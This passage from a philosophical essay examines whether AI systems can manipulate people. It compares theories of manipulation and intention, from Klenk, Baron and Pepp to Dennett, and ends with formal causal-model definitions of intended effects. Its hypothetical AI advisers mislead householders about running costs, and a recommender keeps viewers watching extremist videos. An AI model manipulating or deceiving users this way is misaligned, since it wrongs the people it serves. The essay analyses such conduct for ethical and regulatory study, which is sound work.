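People who require intention can accept these results. They can say that the designer was careless and that the visitors have a good complaint against the company, for negligence rather than manipulation. But their view has the awkward consequence that a company manipulates its customers when it hires a cunning copywriter but not when it replaces him with software that finds better tricks. A company would manipulate less as it automated more of the work and looked less at the results. If unplanned manipulation is the larger threat, as Klenk suspects, then the systems that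 people have most reason to worry about do not count as manipulative under these theories.

### An aim and too little care

Marcia Baron requires less for the *mens rea* of manipulation (the legal term for the state of mind an offence requires). On her view, the manipulator must intend to get the other person to do something, and must show "insufficient concern about the other qua agent" (that is, as someone who makes up her own mind) in how he goes about it. He doesn't have to see what he is doing as manipulation. Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson discuss her view in "Manipulative machines", a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, edited by Jongepier and Klenk (2022).

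The philosopher Kate Manne agrees and adds that even the intention can be unconscious. Her example is Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan has no conscious wish to make them feel guilty, but Manne counts the presents as manipulation anyway.

Baron's theory probably applies to the booking page. The designer wanted people to book, let a tool use whatever method worked, and never checked which method it used. That sounds a lot like insufficient concern for the people visiting the page. So the A/B test is a good counterexample to theories that require an intention to mislead, but a much weaker one to Baron's. Klenk more or less accepts this. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, he suggests that the person running the test may act manipulatively through "indifference or carelessness", and he cites Baron as having similar ideas.

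But the verdict depends on how the designer behaved. If she had banned fake deadlines, inspected the first few winners and had no reason to expect trouble, it would be unfair to accuse her of insufficient concern. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a short piece presenting the argument of "Manipulative machines" to a wider audience, describes a hypothetical case of this kind. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to recommend videos that interest people, measured by how long they watch. The engineer has no idea that it will learn to show Americans of all political views extremist videos that call for insurrection, along with advertisements for guns. It does so because even people who are repelled by the videos keep watching.

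Baron's theory doesn't identify a manipulator here. It isn't clear that the engineer was unconcerned about the viewers, and most people would deny that a recommendation algorithm intends anything. Yet the viewers seem just as badly treated as if somebody had planned it.

### Influence without a reason to offer

Klenk's account of manipulation requires a lack of care, but not an intention to manipulate. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) defines influence as manipulative when it has a goal and its method isn't explained by the purpose of revealing reasons to the person. Klenk used to call this feature "carelessness", but the word suggested that manipulators are lazy. Iago, for example, planned everything meticulously, but he didn't care whether Othello had good reasons for what he came to believe. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) compares manipulation to bullshit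 in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who wants people to believe something false, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true.

On this "indifference view", a function is enough to count as a goal, even if no one has that goal in mind. A subscription that is hard to cancel has the function of keeping subscribers, and a recommender system may have the function of keeping people watching, whether or not anyone intended the particular methods it uses.

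The booking page is manipulative by this standard, however careful or careless its designer was. The tool's function was to increase bookings, and it kept the clock because the clock increased them. Whether the clock gave visitors a good reason to book played no part in the choice. The blind adviser is manipulative too, because its phrases survived training by changing people's minds.

The indifference view also applies where nobody would notice anything wrong. Klenk discusses the philosopher Moti Gorin's case of a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she has worked out that such arguments are the best way to win their votes. Klenk thinks she is still manipulating them. Similarly, if the selling adviser met a heating engineer whom only accurate figures could persuade, it would give him those figures, and on this view it would be manipulating him. Noggle would disagree,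 because the adviser isn't trying to make the engineer's beliefs worse. Susser and colleagues probably would too, since the adviser isn't exploiting a weakness.

The engineer has little to complain about in the answer itself. He could object that he relied on an adviser that would have deceived him if deception had worked better, but this seems to be a fault in the adviser rather than something it did to him.

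The booking page raises the same difficulty. Suppose the version with the clearest table of prices had won. The tool would have kept the table for the same reason it kept the clock, because it produced more bookings. So the clear table seems manipulative too. A defender of Klenk could reply that the company should have selected for whether visitors understood the price, or tested only honest versions. The aim of informing people would then partly explain why the winning page won. This is sensible advice, but if failing to follow it is enough for manipulation, a great deal of ordinary sales testing is manipulative even when it produces helpful pages.

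Harmless small talk is a problem too. Someone who chats to a neighbour about the weather may do it to be liked, without thinking about revealing reasons. Klenk himself uses Noggle's example of dressing up for a job interview to show that an influence can be neither rational persuasion nor coercion and still not look like manipulation. But the applicant presumably chose his suit to make an impression rather than to reveal reasons.

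One could reply that the suit does reveal a reason, because it shows that he is taking the interview seriously, and that a friendly remark gives the neighbour some evidence of friendliness. That is plausible, but a salesman could defend a smile he has practised in the mirror the same way. The theory excludes very little if "revealing reasons" covers all these cases, but if it covers only explicit arguments, most of social life is suspect.

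Klenk acknowledges that the idea of revealing reasons needs more detail, and that there is a risk of counting generative AI as manipulative by its nature, which would not help distinguish its legitimate uses from its illegitimate ones. He suggests comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons to this particular user. A large difference would be a sign of indifference. This test would flag the countdown clock, but it would miss Gorin's politician and the selling adviser with the engineer, because in both cases the honest answer is also the effective one.

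### Mud on the pavement

A definition can also leave out intention by focusing on what happens to the person. Anne Barnhill defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of ideals, in ways that are typically not in that person's interest. She leaves open whether the influence has to be intentional. Allen Wood defines manipulation as influence that gets around or subverts a person's rational decision-making, and he argues that social institutions such as advertising can manipulate people without any individual manipulator. The countdown clock fits both definitions.

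But many things that nobody would call manipulation do the same. Pepp and colleagues imagine Jane, who is superstitious about stepping on cracks. She mistakes a thin streak of mud for a crack, feels a rush of anxiety and steps around it. The mud has given her a false belief, a pointless desire and an unwarranted fear. They also imagine Daniel, who has left a destructive relationship that revolved around drinking. In a shop he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, and suddenly longs to buy alcohol. If such effects were enough for manipulation, a cold snap would manipulate a householder who panicked and ordered the first boiler she was offered.

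To exclude such cases, Pepp and colleagues add a condition. A feature or behaviour that influences people is manipulation only if it is there partly because it tends to influence them in that way. The mud's resemblance to a crack, the stranger's appearance and the cold snaps all fail this condition, because their effects on people don't explain why they occur. The clock meets it, because it is on the booking page as a result of what it does to visitors. Joan's presents meet it too if, as Pepp and colleagues think, she gives them partly because such presents tend to make neglectful relatives feel guilty.

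On its own, the condition would include honest teachers, because a good teacher's explanations are also there for their effect on pupils. Pepp and colleagues offer it only as a necessary condition, to be combined with something like Barnhill's account of the influence itself. Teaching normally improves beliefs, so it doesn't meet that part of the definition. If an accurate lesson happens to panic one pupil, the necessary condition isn't met either, because the panic doesn't explain why the teacher gave the lesson.

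Appealing to explanations or functions still leaves some of the problems with intention. The owner of the A/B-testing tool could use the seller's defence that he aimed at the sale, not the false belief. The tool counted only bookings, not panic or false beliefs, so perhaps its only function was to increase bookings and the panic was a by-product. Instagram could likewise say that its algorithm selected for viewing time, not for bypassing anyone's judgement.

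This defence is easier to test than the seller's. The company could show the page to visitors who have been told that the deadline is fake. If the clock no longer produces extra bookings, it won because it misled people, but if it does just as well, it won for some other reason, perhaps because it brightens up the page. The answer may be a matter of degree, since part of the clock's advantage could come from deception and part from its looks, and Pepp and colleagues require only that the tendency be part of the explanation. The advantage over asking about intentions is that this is an ordinary question about causes, so nobody has to decide what the software wanted, or whether it wanted anything.

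Klenk's notion of function is less definite. He allows a system's goal to come from the plan for its use, among other things. In the A/B case, the designer planned to get a good page, while the tool selected for bookings, and it isn't clear which of these should determine the function. Klenk needs to settle this, because a tool whose function is to produce good pages may just have malfunctioned when it installed the clock.

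### Keep the concept or change it?

These disputes depend on what a definition of manipulation is for. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* distinguishes two standards for choosing a definition. On the narrow standard, a good definition covers all and only the real cases of manipulation. On the broad standard, its practical and moral consequences matter as well. Klenk doesn't choose between them, but he gives reasons to think consequences are important. If a company defines manipulation as hidden influence, it may try to fix the booking page by adding a notice about persuasive design, which leaves visitors to protect themselves. If it adopts the indifference view, it would have to change what its tool selects for.

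Pepp and colleagues describe three options for people who want to talk about manipulative machines. One is to keep the existing concept and argue that it never required intention, so it already covers machines. Their explanatory condition is meant to make this more plausible. Another is to treat the phrase as loose talk. People say that a crime scene "suggests" a burglary without thinking that the scene intends to communicate anything. Calling an algorithm manipulative could be useful in the same way, perhaps because it helps people predict what the algorithm will do or gets them to examine the developers' conduct.

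The remaining option is to revise the concept using the philosopher Sally Haslanger's "ameliorative" method, which asks what legitimate purposes a concept serves and then looks for the version that serves them best. Pepp and colleagues tentatively prefer this option. They suspect that people have a cluster of related concepts of manipulation rather than a single shared one, so it may be a mistake to search for a definition that fits existing usage perfectly.

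They think one purpose of the concept is to find sources of bad influence so that somebody can block them. Looking for streaks of mud that might each upset one passer-by would not be worth the time, but a fake clock that persists because it works will affect every visitor. They also argue that a concept based on intention would identify only people as manipulators, and that it is difficult to regulate how manipulative people are because officials would have to make fallible judgements about those people's minds.

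This last argument seems overstated. Courts regularly judge people's intentions, including in fraud and murder cases, and do it well enough that few people want them to stop. The argument is much stronger for software, which may have no intentions.

There is also a reason to hesitate before revising the concept. The word "manipulation" gets much of its moral force from people like Iago, who are obvious targets for blame. If a booking page can manipulate people, it isn't clear who should be blamed. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* argues that the algorithm itself is the manipulator, but that companies have to take appropriate precautions before releasing it. In practice this is close to the view that manipulation requires intention and that the company was negligent. Both views hold the company responsible for not checking. They differ mainly on whether a rule against "manipulation" covers what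 the company did, which matters a great deal if there is such a rule but no rule about negligent design.

Philosophers have long done some revising of the definition of manipulation, so revising it is less radical than it sounds. Noggle wrote in 1996 that readers who didn't share his sense of what counts as manipulation could take his theory as a recommendation about how to use the word.

The person's complaint may also be separable from the question of who manipulated her. Klenk distinguishes acting manipulatively from being manipulated, and proposes that someone's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. Othello would have been manipulated even if his wife really had been unfaithful, because Iago led him to the belief in a way that wronged him. If he had got the same belief from a bad dream, it would have been a tragedy but not manipulation. This account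 applies whether Iago is a man or a cyborg.

On this view, the visitors to the booking page were manipulated even if the designer didn't act manipulatively. They were entitled not to be given a false deadline, and the false deadline explains why they booked. The Instagram case is harder because the videos might contain no false statements. To decide whether the viewers suffered an injustice, we would need to know what people are entitled to from a system that chooses what they see, and people agree much less about that than about lying.

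### Mere foresight

None of these definitions mentions foresight, but we can work out what each implies about an agent that predicts an effect on someone but does not act in order to produce it.

- Susser and colleagues: foresight is not enough. Someone might bring about a predicted side effect "intentionally" in the broad sense that Bratman allowed, but he doesn't target a weakness unless exploiting it is part of what he is trying to do.
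- Noggle: foresight is not enough, however certain it is, because expecting a lever to move is different from trying to move it.
- Baron: foresight is not enough without the aim of getting the person to do something. If that aim is present, going ahead with a method that one expects to mislead her can supply the insufficient concern.
- Klenk: foresight is neither necessary nor sufficient. What counts is whether the purpose of revealing reasons explains the method.
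- Pepp and colleagues: foresight is neither necessary nor sufficient. A predicted effect counts only if the tendency to produce it helps to explain the behaviour.
- Barnhill and Wood, without that extra condition: the effect can be enough by itself, so it makes no difference whether anyone foresaw it.

So foresight alone doesn't turn an innocent influence into manipulation on any of these theories. The candid adviser isn't manipulating the householder even if it is certain that its figures will turn her away from gas, or that a true warning about carbon monoxide will frighten her too much. Only the definitions based purely on effects might count this as manipulation. Under the doctrine of double effect, the adviser could still be at fault for frightening her, though not for manipulating her.

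The theories disagree about the role of foresight when the agent already wants something from the person. Suppose a seller words his pitch to close a sale and predicts that the customer will misunderstand the running costs, although he doesn't need her to. On Noggle's theory, he can defend himself by saying he wasn't trying to make her believe anything false. Baron can reply that the seller wanted the sale and knew how he was getting it, which is enough to show he didn't care about her judgement. Klenk doesn't need the prediction, because the seller chose the wording to close the sale and not to give her a reason to buy.

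## In what sense can an AI system intend an effect?

Several of these definitions depend on what a manipulator was trying to do or expected to happen. People often describe software in similar terms, as when they say a phone thinks it is in the car park. It is hard to say when such a description of an AI adviser is more than a figure of speech.

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned against using words like "knows" and "believes" too freely for these systems. He imagined Alice asking Bob which country is south of Rwanda. Bob says it is Burundi, understanding that a person is asking and that his answer will affect what she believes. A simple chatbot gives her the same answer, but its core is a model that calculates which words are likely to come next in a text. Shanahan argued that such a chatbot does not understand what Alice wants to know or how its answer will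 affect her beliefs.

If that is true of every AI adviser, none of them can foresee that a householder will turn away from gas, let alone intend it. But Shanahan was describing a simple question-answering system, and he didn't rule out that other systems might deserve such words. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he said he was asking how people should use words, not what machines ultimately are. He thinks the word "belief" applies most naturally to creatures that find something out and then change what they do. A person can check whether a pot is full by looking, which a simple chatbot can't do. The need for caution in using such words shrinks as systems become able to take in images, fetch web pages, run programs or control a robot.

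An adviser that looks up today's tariffs and corrects its comparison has come some way towards that. Being confined to conversation is also less of a handicap for beliefs about the householder herself than for beliefs about pots, because her replies to the adviser are good evidence of what she thinks.

### Predicting with beliefs and desires

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known case for using psychological words whenever they work. His *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to what it is made of. From the design stance, we assume it will do what its maker built it to do, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want,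 given its purpose, and predict that it will act to get what it wants.

Dennett held that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" really is a believer, and that it doesn't have to pass a further test of consciousness. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes his view that some computers are "undeniably" intentional systems, whether or not any computer can be conscious.

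An intention ascribed on these grounds is an *as-if intention*. If we assume that the selling adviser wants a sale and believes this householder will give up on gas if it looks expensive, we can predict that the adviser will open with prices, talk about noise to a customer who worries about the neighbours, and try something else if the customer resists. Nobody could get those predictions by inspecting the billions of numbers inside the model one by one.

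People may adopt this stance without deciding to. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes it as an instinct to infer mental states in anything that can converse with us, and as a source of misconceptions about language models. This is a good reason to distrust a feeling that the adviser is on one's side, but it is a weaker objection to Dennett's strategy, because the strategy's predictions can turn out wrong. For example, if the adviser wants to help the householder, we would expect it to mention the heat pump's faults without being asked.

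A more serious objection is that as-if intentions are too easy to attribute. Dennett himself was happy to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough. He applied the strategy to clams, and even to lightning, which "wants" to find the best way to the ground. If the householder's thermostat has intentions, we learn little from being told that her adviser has them too.

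The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who raised the problem about the terror bomber's intentions, also argued that we should explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only when they unify cases that would otherwise have nothing in common (*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, 1993). If an animal waves its tentacles whenever it meets a certain chemical, the chemical is enough to explain the waving. But another animal might get food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and these episodes might share only a tendency to bring it food. Saying "it wants food" then captures something that a list of triggers would miss. Bennett accepts that this is a matter of degree, but thinks thermostats are too simple to qualify.

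He uses the same test to work out what an animal wants. A monkey that gives a leopard warning might want its companions to believe a leopard is near, or only want them to climb a tree. To show that it wants them to have the belief, we would need a range of cases in which its behaviour always tends to make them think a leopard is near, but doesn't always tend to make them climb.

Bennett's test seems more useful for AI than arguing about whether models have minds. If the blind adviser produces the same stock phrases whenever somebody mentions heating, it is like the animal with the tentacles. But if its phrases differ from customer to customer, and all they have in common is that each tends to change that customer's mind, then it is arguably trying to change people's minds. We would then have been wrong to call it blind, even if its developer never planned for it to do this.

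### Plans and adaptation

The question is easier to answer for some older AI programs. In "belief-desire-intention" systems, inspired partly by Bratman's account of planning, programmers wrote separate components for what the program took to be true, what it was meant to achieve and which plans it had committed itself to, so an investigator could look up the intention. But Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that these frameworks usually leave intention undefined, as a basic notion, and do not combine easily with statistical learning. Ashton describes one exception, a 1990 logic in which Cohen and Levesque defined intentions in terms of goals and beliefs. To apply that definition to a trained network, an investigator would still have to identify the network's goals, which are not listed and labelled either.

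The definition that Carroll and colleagues use requires only that we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about an objective, so it doesn't need any such list. It does need a limit like Bennett's, or thermostats will again count as intending effects.

A system can also intend a behaviour without intending all of its effects. The candid adviser intends to put the price of gas first, but not to turn the householder against gas. To apply the definition to manipulation, we need to know which effects mattered to the plan.

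*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change how they act if their actions had different consequences. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A mouse that goes right because the cheese is usually there would learn to go left if somebody moved the cheese.

A thermostat fails this test on its own, because it would keep turning on the device it controls in a cold room even if someone had replaced the heater with a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about many systems trained by trial and error, whose way of acting is fixed once training ends and would change only with retraining.

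Suppose householders started to find talk of gas prices irritating, and kept their boilers when they heard it. The blind adviser would keep mentioning gas prices until its developer retrained it, so the adaptation would come from the adviser and its training together. The selling adviser could change its argument within the same conversation, because a householder's irritated reply is part of the text it works from. A language model may therefore still adapt after its training has finished.

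### Definitions from criminal law

Ashton wanted definitions that a court might recognise. On his account, the adviser directly intends to change the householder's view if it meets four conditions:

- Alternatives: it could have given a different answer.
- Knowledge: it is capable of observing or inferring whether her view has changed.
- Foreseeable causation: by its own estimate, the answer could change her view.
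- Aim: it aims at or desires the change.

Carroll and colleagues summarise the last condition as a requirement that the result benefit the system, but benefiting from a result is different from aiming at it. The interested adviser benefits when the householder changes their mind, whether or not it was aiming at that change.

Ashton also allows a court to infer that a system aimed at a result if, by the system's own estimate, another available action was less likely to cause it. His example is a man who knows his gun is loaded, points it at someone's head and fires. Taken literally, the rule covers far more than that. The candid adviser could have left out the price of gas, and that would have been less likely to change her mind, so the adviser would count as directly intending to change it. The passengers' deaths in the insurance bombing would also be directly intended, although Ashton treats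 them as a side effect. The rule makes more sense as a way to get evidence about an unclear aim than as part of the definition of an aim.

Ashton counts a means to an end as directly intended if the action causes it and the end can't come about without it. This fits the selling adviser, but requiring the means to be necessary excludes some means the adviser might use. If it frightened the householder about carbon monoxide when a false price would have worked just as well, her fear wouldn't count as directly intended, even though the adviser used it to make the sale. A better test would be whether the fear was part of how the adviser actually made the sale.

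His definition of oblique intent covers side effects that the system is almost certain will follow from its action or from achieving its aim. Suppose the insurance bomber's bomb is unreliable and will probably not go off. The bomber still obliquely intends the deaths, because he is almost certain that everyone will die if it goes off.

The part about success helps with the seller who claimed that he never aimed at a *false* belief. Suppose he quotes a running cost that he knows is wrong. Even if he thinks a sale is unlikely, a customer who buys because she believes him will certainly have a false belief. He obliquely intends that belief, even if he would have preferred the figure to be true, because Ashton's definition of oblique intent doesn't require desire. A patient who has a tooth pulled obliquely intends the pain, although he would rather avoid it.

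Like any standard based on near-certain foresight, oblique intent can count a candid adviser as intending the effects they foresee. This is acceptable in criminal law because a crime also requires a forbidden act, such as killing someone. A definition of manipulation based on oblique intent would need a similar restriction.

### Which part has the intention?

So far "the adviser" has been treated as one thing. In practice it might consist of a trained network, an instruction from the company to sell heat pumps, a record of the conversation, and some tools for checking stock and booking visits.

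It is awkward to say that the network intends to sell. The network is a function that turns text into probabilities for the next piece of text. Another company could run an identical network as a candid adviser by giving it a different instruction. Shanahan thinks it is misleading to speak of the beliefs of something so passive, and the same seems true of its intentions.

Perhaps the intention belongs to a character that the network plays. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a proposal by Shanahan and others to treat a chatbot's conversation as role play, so that people can describe its humanlike talk without assuming a self behind it. The pushy salesman would then intend the sale as Iago intends Othello's ruin. But an actor playing Iago doesn't ruin anybody, whereas the householder really does buy a heat pump. Calling the adviser's behaviour role play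 may help us judge whether it has a self, but it doesn't make the influence any less real.

An AI system's intent might also be found in a single chain of reasoning. Many systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, and one of these might read "She worries about bills, so lead with gas prices to get the booking." This is a plan to influence her, even if it isn't kept after the conversation. However, a system may not need a written plan to slant a conversation briefly. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) thought that the models of the time needed long chains of reasoning only for relatively complicated plans.

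Sometimes no single part of an AI system contains the whole plan. One model might write ten replies without predicting their effect on sales, while another program estimates how likely each is to produce a booking and sends the one with the highest estimate. Kenton and colleagues note that goal-directed systems can be made of parts that aren't agents. Ashton compares intention in a company with the way a swarm of bees chooses a new home, where scouts inspect different sites and the colony gradually settles on one.

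It seems sensible to look for the smallest unit that adapts its behaviour to the effect. For the selling adviser, that unit is the network together with its instruction and the conversation. For the ten replies, it is the whole arrangement. For the blind adviser, that unit has to include the training. This conflicts with Ashton's requirement that the intention exist when the system acts, because training may have finished months before the householder asked her question.

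A court in Singapore faced a similar gap in time in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the going rate, using a price its programmer had set nine months earlier for when the market had no data. Because the program always gave the same output for the same input, the court asked what the programmer had known when he wrote it. Ashton cites a suggestion that systems which learn their behaviour might need different rules, which would treat the programmer like an employer and the system like his agent.

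### Unstable beliefs, uncertain goals

Even after choosing the right unit, we may not be able to say what it believes or wants. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind accept Dennett's approach but explain why it is harder to use on language models than on animals. If we know two of three things (what an agent believes, what it wants and what it does), we can often work out the third. A dog's wants are fairly obvious, so we can infer something about its beliefs from its behaviour. This is harder with language models because researchers disagree about what they want, if anything.

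A model's beliefs are also less stable than an animal's. A change in the prompt may alter what the model treats as true or make it play a role, and it is difficult to tell from outside which has happened. An AI adviser that overstates the price of gas could be trying to make a sale, repeating a wrong figure from its instructions, or imitating a salesman. A man who praises gas boilers and then removes his own gives evidence that he was insincere, but a conversation with a model may include no such separate action. Systems that book visits and move money provide more evidence of this kind, though Smith and colleagues warn that behaviour outside the laboratory also has more possible explanations.

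Language models may still have intentions despite this instability. A salesman who decides during a phone call to mislead a customer has intended to mislead her, even if he soon forgets about it. Similarly, a goal that lasts for one conversation could be enough for an AI adviser to wrong a householder. But the instability undermines any inference from that conversation to the next. Whether the adviser intended to mislead her or was candid with her, that conversation alone wouldn't establish whether the system is deceptive in general.

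Smith and colleagues also distinguish acting because of an effect on someone's mind from following a learned habit. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner about needing the toilet, but it may only have learned that whining opens doors. Continuing to whine at a plainly sceptical owner would suggest a habit. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, has a view about what his opponent will think, and would play differently if that view changed.

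### What foreseeing would mean

Courts need to know whether a defendant foresaw a result, and Ashton hopes this will be easier to establish for algorithms, because investigators can look inside them. He also notes that some algorithms never explicitly predict the results of their actions. For a language model, "it foresaw her reaction" could mean at least three things.

The weakest reading is that the model could have predicted her reaction if someone had asked. A model may have this ability without using it. A heating engineer who could have worked out that a remark would frighten a customer, but never thought about it, was thoughtless but didn't foresee her fear. On this reading, the effect was at most foreseeable.

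A stronger meaning is that the model represents her likely reaction while producing the answer. That is closer to what people mean by foresight, but the representation might still make no difference to what the model writes. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) found a gap of this kind. Kwon gave language models messages from people sharing something they had made, some of whom wanted praise and some criticism. A probe, a simple program trained to read information from a model's internal activity, could tell the two groups apart in all six models. Yet three of the six often gave unwanted feedback to people who wanted praise. One small model gave these people a suitable reply only about 65% of the time. This rose to 98% when Kwon adjusted the model's internal activity in a direction related to what the probe had found.

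Kwon worked alone with fairly small models, and he studied what users wanted rather than how a reply would affect them, so his results support the point about foresight only by analogy. But they show that finding information inside a model isn't enough to show that the model used it. If a probe found "she will turn away from gas" inside the candid adviser, we would have some evidence that it foresaw the change but no evidence that it was trying to cause it.

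In the strongest sense of foresight, the system's prediction of an effect influences its answer. Even this is not enough for intention. An adviser that predicts its carbon monoxide warning will frighten the householder, and so looks for calmer words, is using its prediction to prevent that fear.

A developer might try to avoid this problem by building an adviser that doesn't predict customers' reactions but is still rewarded for sales. The legal doctrine of "wilful blindness", which Ashton describes, should discourage this. Under it, courts have sometimes treated people who deliberately avoided learning a fact as though they knew it, including company officers who left the illegal parts of the work to their subordinates.

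## Can a formula separate intended effects from foreseen ones?

An adviser that predicts a householder's fear may use the prediction to frighten her or to avoid frightening her, so a definition of intention must specify how the predicted effect influenced the adviser's choice. Some computer scientists have tried to write such a definition as a formula, but they are far from agreeing on one. *Towards Responsible AI* calls the formal definition of intention an open problem and mentions that Shoham and Leyton-Brown, in a well-known book on multi-agent systems, called the attempt to formalize it the road to hell.

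The proposals most relevant to manipulation test whether an effect is intended much as Anscombe did. She asked whether a man could accept that the effect wouldn't follow and still have his reason to act. The formulas use the opposite case, in which the effect is going to happen anyway. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. She would stop if they were certain to grow without her, so she intends the growth. If her watering also leaves a puddle on the windowsill, she wouldn't stop just because the puddle was certain to appear anyway, so the puddle is only a side effect.

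### Drawing the decision

To apply this test to an adviser, we need to say what depends on what. A *causal influence model* does this with a diagram and a set of equations. Each variable is a point in the diagram, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The agent's decision is one variable, usually drawn as a square. Its utility, drawn as a diamond, is a number that measures how well things have gone by the agent's own standards. Every other variable, such as whether the householder has turned away from gas, is a chance variable, drawn as a circle. An arrow from a variable into the decision means that the agent knows that variable's value when it chooses.

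Every variable except the decision has an equation that gives its value based on the variables pointing to it and on background factors that the model doesn't explain, like the householder's mood. A *setting* is a complete list of values for the background factors. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing, given what it knows. Once we fix the setting and the policy, the equations determine everything else. If we know only how likely each setting is, we can still calculate the policy's expected utility, which is its average utility over all the settings, weighted by their probabilities.

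The formulas also rely on an operation called an intervention, which replaces one variable's equation with a value chosen from outside and leaves the other equations alone. This differs from learning the variable's value. If we learn that a householder prefers heat pumps, it becomes more likely that she read a report favouring them. If we *set* her preference, we learn nothing about what she read, because we have cut the arrow from the report to her view. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) explains this with a hierarchy due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Prediction requires only correlations. Working out the effect of an intervention also requires knowing which way the causes run. Questions about what would have happened, including the test for intention, require the underlying equations as well.

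The diagram normally represents the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him, and is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis's diagram shows the pedestrian and his uncle as two different men, so it has no arrow from running over the pedestrian to his uncle's death. He therefore didn't intend to kill his uncle by running him over. Similarly, the blind adviser's diagram, if it has one, has no variable for the householder's view.

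### Guaranteeing the effect

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives two definitions for agents that maximise expected utility. The first defines *intending to affect* a variable. An agent chose its action in order to affect a variable if some other action would have been at least as good had the variable been fixed at the value the chosen action gives it.

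This simple version fails when an agent has two reasons to act and either would be enough. In another of their examples, Louis plants a bomb under a lunch table. He gains 50 points if his cousin Rufus dies and another 50 if Sibella, who is eating with Rufus, dies. If either were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other. The simple version therefore implies that he intends neither death.

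Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by guaranteeing a set of variables together. If Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, guaranteeing both deaths removes his reason to plant the bomb, so he intends both. They also require the set to be minimal, meaning that no smaller set would be enough to remove his reason. If Louis wanted only Rufus dead, guaranteeing Rufus's death would be enough by itself, so Sibella's death would not count as intended.

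The second definition covers *intending to bring about* a particular outcome. The agent must intend to affect the variable, the outcome must be possible given the action, and no other possible value of the variable can be better for the agent. A doctor who performs a dangerous operation for lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives. He intends the cure and not the death because the cure is the better outcome.

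Ward and colleagues build on the first definition and find two faults in the second, from 2018. They imagine a recommender system that earns a point when a viewer watches something. Sometimes a viewer falls asleep with the app running. This is the best possible outcome for the system, but nothing it does makes people fall asleep. Under the 2018 definition, the system intends this outcome because it is the best one, so an agent can intend something it knows it can't influence. The system also doesn't intend ordinary watching, because that is only second best, even though ordinary watching is the whole reason for its choices.

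Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recognized that considering only the best outcome is a problem when results are uncertain. They note that someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes, rather than intends, to win the jackpot, and might be happy with any large prize. But a sales adviser that would most like to sell both a heat pump and a ten-year service contract surely intends to sell the heat pump, even if it cannot sell the contract.

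### The inequality

Ward and colleagues therefore drop the ranking of outcomes and make the guarantee more precise. In slightly simplified notation, their condition is:

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed in W)

- π is the policy the agent followed.
- π′ is an alternative policy. It comes from the *reference set*, the other policies with which we compare π.
- EU is expected utility, by the agent's own estimate.
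- Y is a set of variables that includes the effect we are asking about.
- W is the group of settings in which the guarantee applies (strictly, each variable in Y has its own group). In those settings, every variable in Y takes the value that π would have given it. In all others, it responds to π′ in the normal way.

The agent intentionally causes the effect in a setting if that setting belongs to W, the inequality holds for some alternative policy π′, and the inequality would fail if we removed anything from Y or W. The left side is what the agent expected from its actual policy π. The right side is what it could have expected from π′ if the effect had happened anyway. If the right side is at least as large, the effect was what made π worth choosing over π′.

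In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If we guarantee that the car will be destroyed whether or not he sets the fire, Bob still sets it, because he still wants the money. If we guarantee him the money instead, he leaves the garage alone. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, even if he was certain of both.

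Their robot surgeon example shows why the settings matter. The robot operates on a patient who will certainly die without surgery and will probably die with it. Suppose surgery gives him a one in five chance of survival, and survival is worth 1 point. Operating has an expected utility of 0.2, and not operating has 0. If the patient were guaranteed to survive in just those settings where surgery would have saved him, the expected utility of not operating would also rise to 0.2, so the surgeon intends his survival in those settings. Guaranteeing his death in the other settings adds nothing to the expected utility of not operating, so minimality removes it. If the patient dies on the table, the surgeon's action was a cause of the death and the surgeon was open about the risk, but it didn't intend the death. A definition that mentioned only the variable "whether the patient lives" couldn't separate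 the intended survival from the unintended death.

The same device deals with the sleeping viewer. In settings where he falls asleep, he would have "watched" under any policy, so guaranteeing that he "watches" makes no difference. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision was an actual cause of that outcome in its own model of the world.

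### Three advisers in numbers

We can calculate verdicts for the advisers using invented numbers. In each version, the adviser chooses between two reports, only one of which will turn the householder away from gas.

1. The candid adviser earns 1 point if a reviewer marks its report as accurate. The full report earns the mark and also changes her view. The brief report leaves out too much to earn it, and leaves her view alone.
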